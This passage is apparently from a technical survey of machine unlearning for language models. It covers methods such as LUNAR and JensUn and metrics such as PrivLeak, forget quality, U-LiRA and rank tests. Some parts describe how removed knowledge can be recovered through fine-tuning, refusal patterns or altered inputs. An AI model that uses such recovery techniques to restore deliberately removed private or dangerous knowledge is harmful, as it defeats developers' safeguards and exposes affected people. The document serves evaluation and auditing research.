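Their method, LUNAR, first collects questions that the original model declines to answer. These can be harmful requests or questions about things that do not exist. For the second type, the researchers had GPT-4 write 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. LUNAR averages the model's activations on the collected questions and subtracts the average for the forget set. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that leads from questions about removed facts to questions the model cannot answer.

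LUNAR then adjusts part of one middle layer so that removed questions produce activations shifted in this direction, while retained questions produce the same activations as before. The researchers choose the layer where this adjustment produces replies closest to a polite statement of ignorance and furthest from irrelevant reasons for not answering, such as danger. The method takes little compute because it changes so few weights, and their best values can be calculated directly.

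JensUn, the method that *Unlearning That Lasts* introduces, also belongs here because it trains the model toward a fixed reply, "No idea" by default, though its mathematics might suggest an uninformed spread. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's prediction and that reply, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. The researchers also tried a hash sign, a comma and a blank space as the reply, and these worked about as well. A second term keeps the model's predictions on retained questions close to the original model's.

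The divergence lies between 0 and 0.69 nats per token, so training cannot keep improving the loss by pushing some probability ever lower. When the target is a fixed reply, the loss at each position depends only on the probability of the next token in that reply. It does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided between Astana and Almaty, so minimizing it does not directly push the true answer below its rivals.

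*Unlearning That Lasts* tested JensUn on 100 little-known facts about events such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. The researchers asked each question in 15 different wordings, with and without other questions before it, and counted a fact as remembered if any reply was correct. By this test, Llama-3.2-3B remembered 76% of the facts before removal and none after JensUn. Its accuracy on related facts hardly changed, at 52.3% compared with 52.6%. After NPO, another removal method, the model still remembered 6% of the facts, and its accuracy on related ones fell to 16%.

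Whether a statement of ignorance is natural depends on how the model responds to subjects that were never in its training data. Shen and colleagues write that the retrained model openly states that it cannot answer, but their own example contradicts this. When asked for the date of a contract between two invented companies, the retrained model made one up, while the model treated with LUNAR replied that it could not determine the date. Researchers have since used such refusals to recover most of the questions that LUNAR removed.

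Shen and colleagues note that recent chat models decline to name the capital of an imaginary country. If a model usually does the same for unfamiliar authors, declining to name Abilov's birthplace would be honest and would also match a retrained model. Models trained on *TOFU* or on invented contracts are probably misleading guides to this behavior, because they were trained to answer every question of that form.

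### Where the standards disagree

Suppose one retained article says that Abilov never left the city of his birth, and another places his childhood home in Astana. A retrained model might combine the two and give Astana a probability of 0.5. This is natural under the definition of Golatkar and colleagues, who count only what an observer can learn beyond what the retained data reveals. For example, anyone can guess that a forgotten photograph of a face shows two eyes.

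Matching Abilov to unseen authors would instead lower the probability of Astana to about 0.04, which would be over-suppression. But if Abilov wants nobody to learn his birthplace, a probability of 0.5 is too high. In that case, the developer would do better to add the two articles to the forget set. This lowers the natural level too, so the developer can aim for it without leaving evidence of the removal.

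Famous people pose the opposite problem, because a lack of knowledge about them is suspicious however the developer produces it. In another test, JensUn reduced a model's accuracy on questions about ten well-known people from 78.6% to 6.1%. A chatbot that couldn't identify Stephen King would attract attention even if its developer had retrained it from scratch without any text about him, because observers would compare it with other companies' chatbots, not with a retrained version of the same one. Every equally famous author also appears in the model's training data, so none can serve as held-out data. An obscure fact about a famous person, such as an old address, is much easier to remove without attracting attention, since most models can't supply it anyway.

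Plausible guesses can do harm when the removed knowledge is a false accusation. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that an accountant was convicted of fraud, and the developer lowers the probability of "fraud". If a user asks what the accountant was convicted of, the model may output a new false accusation, such as "theft" or "bribery". A retrained model could make the same mistake, because the question implies that there was a conviction. A reply that the model has no record of any conviction is much better, even if it shows that the developer has intervened.

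Removing false data sometimes restores the right answer. Kurmanji and colleagues trained a network with the labels swapped on 100 images from two classes, then used SCRUB to forget those images. A measure of how often the network confused the two classes fell from 92.0 to 19.7, close to the 18.3 of a retrained network. SCRUB pushes the network away from the false labels as hard as it can, but the retained images still taught it what each class looks like.

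When the removed knowledge is dangerous, it does little harm if people can tell that it was removed. But matching a model retrained without that knowledge may be too weak a goal, because a model trained on ordinary chemistry could still work out some of the answers.

### Whether suppression makes content harder to recover

An answer with a natural probability can appear in a model's replies without revealing that it is correct. The retrained model names Almaty slightly more often than Astana, so an observer cannot tell from its replies or its probabilities which city is right. Heavy suppression keeps an answer out of practically all replies, but the over-suppressed model's probabilities still reveal that Astana is correct.

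Suppressed content may be harder to restore through further training. *Unlearning That Lasts* fine-tuned treated models on 200 well-known facts unrelated to the forgotten ones to see whether the forgotten facts would return. The table compares models after short and long unlearning. The last column shows how a judge rated their replies to ordinary requests before the fine-tuning, where 0.5 means as good as the original model's.

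| Method | Facts remembered after fine-tuning (200 steps of unlearning) | Facts remembered after fine-tuning (2,000 steps of unlearning) | Quality of replies after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 51% | 0% | 0.03 |
| NPO | 8% | 26% | 0.15 |
| JensUn | 27% | 8% | 0.39 |

Longer unlearning helped with gradient difference and JensUn but made things worse with NPO. The researchers suspect that it helps by moving the model further from its original state, which makes the facts harder to restore. With gradient difference, however, the facts stayed removed largely because the model was ruined. JensUn gives the best evidence that more unlearning can keep facts from being restored in a model that still works. Its loss does not directly push the true answer's probability below that of other answers, so the protection may not come from an extremely low probability.

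The additional training that Yin and colleagues used does lower the answers' probabilities directly. It provided protection but also weakened the models' other abilities.

A high error rate offers little assurance that knowledge has been removed, because the information left in the weights matters more than how low the answer's probability has become. Golatkar and colleagues used gradient ascent to make networks forget a whole class of images, and the error on that class rose to 100%, the same as after retraining without that class. But these networks could relearn the forgotten images very quickly. Networks treated with noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the images.

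None of these experiments compares two equally capable models that differ only in whether the forgotten answer is at its natural level or far below it. Until one does, the case for deliberate over-suppression is strongest for dangerous knowledge, where a visible trace does little harm. For personal data, the trace is definitely harmful and the extra protection is uncertain.

### Leaving the data out from the start

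If a developer filters out unwanted data before the first training run, the model never learns it. The removal then cannot cause over-suppression, because no training step teaches the model to avoid the right answer.

The retrained models in unlearning experiments show, on a small scale, the effect of leaving data out. In the tests by Qin and colleagues on news articles, a model trained without the forget set scored 33.1 on questions about the missing articles, compared with 62.9 for one trained on everything. The retrained model could still get a good part of the answers through guesswork and related news. On questions about the retained articles, the two models scored almost the same, 53.8 and 54.3. Both had already been trained on other text, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a filter would work on the enormous collections that developers use for the first stage of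 training.

Requests to delete personal data mostly arrive after training, and retraining from scratch is slow. Di and colleagues needed 26 hours to retrain an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The slower version of their unlearning method took about four hours, and the faster one took less than a minute.

Filtering suits dangerous knowledge better, since a developer can decide in advance to leave out, for example, detailed work on enhancing viruses. The filter has to identify that material in billions of documents. One that is too narrow will miss passages that describe the same methods in other words, and one that is too broad will remove ordinary biology that doctors and students need.

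A filtered model can also acquire the missing knowledge later, if someone with the weights trains it on the documents the developer left out or a user pastes one into a prompt. Developers may therefore still want to add refusal training. An observer could then learn from the refusals which subjects the developer considers dangerous, though not what the missing documents said.

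## How to test whether a result is natural

A test of removal must detect both too little and too much suppression, but many published scores detect only one. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) rates unlearning methods on *TOFU* by averaging a forgetting score and a usefulness score. The forgetting score rises whenever the model reproduces less of the true answer or gives it a lower probability, even if that probability is already low. When Llama-2 7B had to forget ten authors, gradient difference scored 0.77, while a model retrained without those authors scored 0.71. Gradient difference left the model less useful than retraining did but scored higher because it suppressed the answers more, so this average would rank a method that suppresses too much above a perfect removal.

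Automated research can make the problem worse. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) had a small language model propose 65 loss functions per run, trained a model with each, and kept the best-scoring ones. For the same ten authors, the best-scoring loss cut the average probability of the true answers to 0.01, compared with 0.15 in the retrained model.

### PrivLeak

*MUSE* includes a two-sided score called PrivLeak. Lee and colleagues start with a membership inference method, Min-K% Prob, which judges how familiar a text is to the model from the text's least likely tokens. They then compare forgotten articles with held-out ones. Take every possible pair of one forgotten and one held-out article, and count the share of pairs in which the forgotten article looks less familiar. This share is called the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of forgotten articles that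 a tester would flag as unfamiliar against the share of held-out articles flagged, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The formula is

PrivLeak = (AUC of the treated model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

Ten forgotten and ten held-out articles make 100 pairs. If the forgotten article looks less familiar in 50 of them after retraining, the AUC is 0.5. A treated model with an AUC of 0.8 then has a PrivLeak of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or +60%, which means overshoot. An AUC of 0.2 gives −60%, which means incomplete removal.

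The sign depends on which pairs are counted. Many papers on membership inference count the pairs in which the training item looks *more* familiar, which would turn 0.8 into 0.2 and reverse the conclusion. The *MUSE* results table contains a mistake of this kind. It labels one method's score of +109.6 on news articles as incomplete removal.

The table below shows the 2024 results. The last two columns show how well each model answered questions about forgotten and retained news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100.

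| Model | PrivLeak, news | PrivLeak, Harry Potter | Forgotten news | Retained news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | −57.5 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | −25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, with retain-set training | 108.1 | −26.5 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on retained text | −96.1 | −40.2 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 24.4 | −24.3 | 0 | 0 |
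| NPO, with retain-set training | 105.8 | −30.8 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO, kept close to the original on retained text | −95.8 | −43.5 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | −99.8 | −57.5 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 109.6 | 56.5 | 21.2 | 28.3 |

The last two methods start by training a copy of the model further on the forget set. The task vectors method subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights, and Who's Harry Potter steers the original model's predictions away from the copy's.

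The retrained model's AUC on news was 0.47, so a PrivLeak of 108.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. After gradient ascent with retain-set training, a forgotten article looked less familiar than an unseen one in about 98% of pairs. Yet the unlearned model scored 31.0 on questions about the forgotten articles, close to the retrained model's 33.1, so someone who tested it only with questions would have judged the removal natural.

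Lee and colleagues count a PrivLeak score within 5% of zero as a pass. Plain gradient ascent came closest on news, at 5.2, but its model could no longer answer any questions about the retained articles. A model this damaged probably assigns similarly low probabilities to forgotten and unseen articles, which brings PrivLeak close to zero. PrivLeak is also an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

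Newer methods get much closer to zero. On news, EvoMU's best loss function scored 4.4. GROM scored −3.8 by calculating a single change to a few layers that lowers the logits of words distinctive to the forget set. Neither model matched the retrained model on other measures. EvoMU's model still had too much knowledge of the forgotten articles, scoring 51.2 where the retrained model scored 33.3. GROM's model scored 24.0 on those articles and 26.4 on the retained ones, about half the retrained model's 53.8. On the Harry Potter books, GROM scored −0.2 and EvoMU −27.3.

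A good result on one data set may not carry over to another. One loss strongly suppressed the *TOFU* answers, but when Batorski and Swoboda used it unchanged on news, PrivLeak was −99.8, about the same as with no removal.

Compressing a model can reverse the sign of its score. SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model for comparison, scored +72.9 on news at full precision. It scored −99.8 after Batorski and colleagues rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. The same rounding moved the retrained model's score only to −2.1. A developer who tests the full-precision model could therefore find overshoot, then release a compressed model with the opposite error.

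PrivLeak also varies with how the tester splits the data. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained model's AUC can differ from 0.5 if the forgotten and held-out texts already differed, for example because one set is older. Because PrivLeak divides by that AUC, the same difference between the two models can produce different scores. If the treated model's AUC is 0.1 higher than the retrained model's, PrivLeak is +33% when the retrained AUC is 0.3 but only +14% when it is 0.7. The highest possible scores are +233% and +43%, respectively. Publishing both AUCs would avoid the problem.

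### Forget quality

*TOFU* compares the treated and retrained models across the whole forget set, using a measure called the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same format. For a question about the genre in which the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes, the paraphrase names historical fiction and one of the wrong answers names romance. The truth ratio is

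*R* = average over the wrong answers of *P*(wrong answer)^(1/length) / *P*(paraphrase)^(1/length),

where *P* is the model's probability for the whole answer after the question, and length is the number of tokens. The exponent turns each probability into an average per token, so that long answers don't look unlikely merely because they are long. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the exact original wording.

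If the paraphrase has an average probability of 0.5 per token and the wrong answers have 0.2, *R* is 0.4. A model that knows the answer tends to have a low *R*, and over-suppression raises *R* above its value in a retrained model.

The tester then compares the treated and retrained models' truth ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of questions with a truth ratio of *x* or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two models' values of *F*(*x*) at any *x*. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality". The test is two-sided, so forget quality falls whether the treated model's ratios are too low or too high, and the tester has to look at the ratios to learn which error occurred.

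The original experiments tried four methods, including gradient ascent and training on "I do not know". When the models had to forget two authors, no method brought the p-value above 0.05, even after ten epochs. With larger forget sets, some models reached high p-values, but by then they were unusable. *TULIP* (2026) still uses forget quality for *TOFU* and for invented contracts.

A high p-value does not prove that two models are equal, because a test on a small sample can miss a large difference. Suppose half of a treated model's truth ratios are below 0.8, compared with a quarter of the retrained model's, and this is the largest gap between the two distributions. With the 40 questions about two authors, the p-value is about 0.16, which many researchers would accept as a pass. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, the same gap gives a p-value below one in ten billion.

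The choice of reference answers matters too. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget two authors. The base-10 logarithm of forget quality, scored on paraphrased answers, rose from −20.73 to −5.03, which is still a clear failure but would look like great progress in a ranking. The model kept giving some of the original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. Forget quality dropped drastically when the researchers scored the original wording instead.

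Their alternative, FADE, does not rely on fixed answers. It draws 100 answers to each question from the retrained model and 100 from the treated one, then measures how much less likely each model's answers are under the other model. In the earlier example, the retrained model outputs "Astana" about 4% of the time, and the word is 40 million times less likely under the over-suppressed model. This adds 0.04 × log(40 million), or about 0.7, to the score. The reverse comparison adds only about 0.04, because the over-suppressed model almost never outputs "Astana", so its answers hardly show what is missing. Cho and colleagues also measured how much two models differ because of training randomness alone, which gives a realistic target above zero. Measured by FADE, many methods left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning.

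Comparing whole distributions can still miss errors in individual items. Suppose two questions would have truth ratios of 0.5 and 2 after retraining, but have ratios of 2 and 0.5 after a removal. The distributions match perfectly, even though the removal has over-suppressed one answer and left the other too likely.

### Likelihood-ratio tests for single items

The stronger attacker that Kurmanji and colleagues tried against SCRUB judged each image separately, using many networks trained for the purpose. The version of this test in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, called U-LiRA, works as follows:

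1. Train many models on data that includes the item, and apply the unlearning method to each of them.
2. Train as many again without the item.
3. In every model, record the probability *p* of the correct answer and convert it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
4. Fit a bell curve to the readings from each group.
5. Take the same reading from the model under test, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

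In an invented example, models not trained on Abilov's biography have an average reading of −3.2 for "Astana", with a standard deviation of 0.5. Models that unlearned it average −5.0, with a standard deviation of 1. The model under test gives "Astana" a probability of 0.01, for a reading of −4.6. At that reading, the curve for models that unlearned the biography is about 23 times as high as the curve for models not trained on it. If both histories were equally likely beforehand, there is a 96% chance that the model unlearned the biography. The test works for both overshoot and incomplete removal because it uses examples to estimate where the unlearning method tends to leave the reading.

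The researchers tested this with CIFAR-10. They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of the images and had each one forget 40 different sets of 200 images, which produced 10,240 classifiers per unlearning method. Each image in the chosen class then had 128 models for each of the two curves. Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and an ordinary attack that applies one rule to all images were both more than 78% accurate. After the two best unlearning methods, the ordinary attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the ordinary attack's.

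Even when a method lowered the risk on average, some of the forgotten images became easier to identify than before, as did many images that nobody had asked to remove. One method, which combines gradient ascent with retain-set training, had this effect on nearly 70% of the retained images in the class. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) therefore tests retained items as well as removed ones, and uses altered copies of the data to reduce the compute needed to train the comparison models. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* likewise found that existing tests had underestimated risks to individual items.

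*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* also ran U-LiRA on Google's language model PaLM 2. The data to be forgotten consisted of 100 random strings, 100 private facts, such as a named woman's salary, and 100 false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheese and cardboard. Twenty models learned all of this data and 20 did not. U-LiRA was at least 80% accurate on the private facts and false answers throughout unlearning. With one unlearning method, the random strings were hardest to identify after two epochs. They then became easier to identify as their losses grew abnormally large, and by the tenth epoch they were as easy to identify as before unlearning.

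Stopping the unlearning of each item at its own natural level did not reliably prevent over-suppression when the researchers tried it on the random strings. They dropped each string from training once its probability fell below the average in models that had never seen it. Many of the probabilities kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign a low probability to any random string. U-LiRA was still more than 75% accurate at the end.

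The test has weaknesses. A bell curve fits badly if an unlearning method leaves an item far too likely in some runs and far too unlikely in others. Chance can also change the result. When the researchers repeated the removal of one image 100 times, changing only the order of the training data, U-LiRA gave the wrong answer ten times. The main obstacle, though, is the number of models needed. A 2023 competition required more than 500 copies of each model, which Maini and colleagues considered infeasible for language models.

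### Controls that the model never learned

Without a retrained model, a tester can compare the removed item with similar items that the model has never seen. For Abilov's birthplace, these controls could be the birthplaces of 99 other authors, invented in the same way as Abilov but kept out of training. The questions should have the same wording, and the cities should be about equally well known, with names that split into about the same number of tokens. Otherwise "Astana" might stand out for reasons unrelated to the removal.

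Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, developed a score of this kind. For each control, they divide the removed item's loss by the sum of that loss and the control's loss, then average the results. The result is 0.5 if both losses are 3, and 0.75 if the removed item's loss is 9 and the control's is 3. The full version compares the average in the treated model with the average in a model that never saw the item. Another version, which needs less computation, estimates the natural level from the original model, using unseen texts that resemble the removed one.

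They tried both versions on a translation model with 220 million parameters and report that the one that needs less computation worked about as well. They also found that gradient ascent on a set of sentences affected similar sentences from the training data but had almost no effect on similar sentences the model had never seen. This helps testers, because controls are useful only if the removal doesn't affect them. The random strings in PaLM 2 suggest that removal may sometimes affect the controls too. If a model learns to assign low probability to every random string, the controls become less likely along with the removed item, and the comparison shows nothing unusual.

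### The rank test

The simplest way to use controls is to rank the removed item among them by loss. If the model treats Abilov's birthplace like the 99 others, each of the 100 positions is equally likely. The one-sided p-value for overshoot is

*p* = (1 + number of controls with a loss at least as high) / 100.

If three controls have a loss at least as high as Abilov's, *p* is 4/100. The smallest possible value is 1/100, when his loss is the highest. A two-sided test also has to allow for an unusually low loss, which doubles the smallest value to 2/100. At a threshold of 1%, a single removal can therefore fail the one-sided test only if its loss is the highest, and it can never fail the two-sided test. Because *p* depends only on rank, losses of 6.1 and 20.7 also give the same value if the highest loss among the controls is 6.

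Stronger evidence about one item requires more controls. With 999 controls, for example, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/1,000. A developer who has removed many items can instead combine their ranks. If 40 items were removed, about four should rank in the top tenth of their controls by chance. The probability that 12 or more would do so by chance is about 1 in 2,600, assuming the items are independent. Questions about the same author are not fully independent, so the evidence would be weaker than this figure suggests.

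Combining ranks can also reveal a mixture of overshoot and incomplete removal. Suppose 12 of the 40 items are in the top tenth and another 12 are in the bottom tenth. The average rank might be ordinary, but 24 items are in the two outer tenths, where we would expect only eight. If the items are independent, the chance of a count that high is less than one in ten million.

### False alarms when there are many candidates

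An outsider who doesn't know which item the developer removed has to test every candidate, and some ordinary items will look extreme by luck. The table assumes the developer removed nothing. The outsider compares each candidate with the same 99 controls and raises an alarm if the candidate's loss is higher than that of every control.

| Candidates | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one | Controls needed to keep that chance below 5% |
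|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 5% | 96 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 17% | 381 |
| 200 | 2 | 67% | 3,801 |

With 200 candidates and 99 controls, the chance of a false alarm is 200/299, because the highest loss is equally likely to belong to any of them. An observer who tested the 200 authors in *TOFU* this way would probably accuse a developer of removing someone even if the developer had removed nothing. Trying several prompts or statistics and reporting only the most striking result raises the chance of a false alarm in the same way.

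A developer who knows which items were removed can test only those items, and so needs far fewer controls than an outsider who has to search for them.

### Carrying out an audit

An auditor should first choose the level of access to test with, based on who will be able to use the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a test that uses only the model's replies gives little information about the risk. The auditor should also test the exact version that people will use, including any compression.

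Next, the auditor chooses a reference, ideally several models retrained with different random seeds. If retraining even one model is too expensive, the auditor needs controls, and should choose them before looking at any results. The auditor can also check the controls on the original model, where the removed items should look more familiar than the controls. If they don't, the test may be too weak to detect anything.

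The auditor then chooses a two-sided statistic, such as the share of removed items that fall in the top or bottom tenth of the controls, and decides how large a difference would matter. Without that threshold, a pass means only that the test detected no difference.

The required sample size depends on that difference. Suppose the auditor wants to show that the AUC is within 0.05 of an expected 0.5. With 40 removed and 40 control items, the 95% margin of error is about 0.13, so even a measured AUC of 0.5 would not show this. With 400 of each, the margin is about 0.04. *MUSE* uses a stricter tolerance of 5%, equivalent to 0.025 around an AUC of 0.5, which would require more than 1,000 of each.

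With these choices made, the auditor can test each kind of signal in turn:

1. In the text, compare how often the model refuses, gives the true answer or breaks down on removed items and on controls. To see whether an answer with a natural probability of 0.04 has disappeared, the auditor needs at least 74 replies, since fewer would leave more than a 5% chance of missing it by luck.
2. With probabilities, compute the loss on the words that carry each fact, not on the whole sentence, and rank it among the controls.
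3. With the weights, compare internal activations on removed items and controls, using a trained detector if necessary. The detector should face people and facts that were absent from its training. Gradients deserve a separate check.

Running three tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the auditor can require a p-value below about 1.7% in each to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

A model that passes has shown no large abnormality on the chosen items, prompts and signals, but slightly different inputs may still reveal one. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to forgotten CIFAR-10 images and compared treated classifiers with retrained ones. For more than 7% of the forgotten images, the treated classifier recognised altered versions that the retrained one did not. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be an unusually worded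 question.

A pass also doesn't rule out recovery by someone who trains the model further or compares it with an old version.
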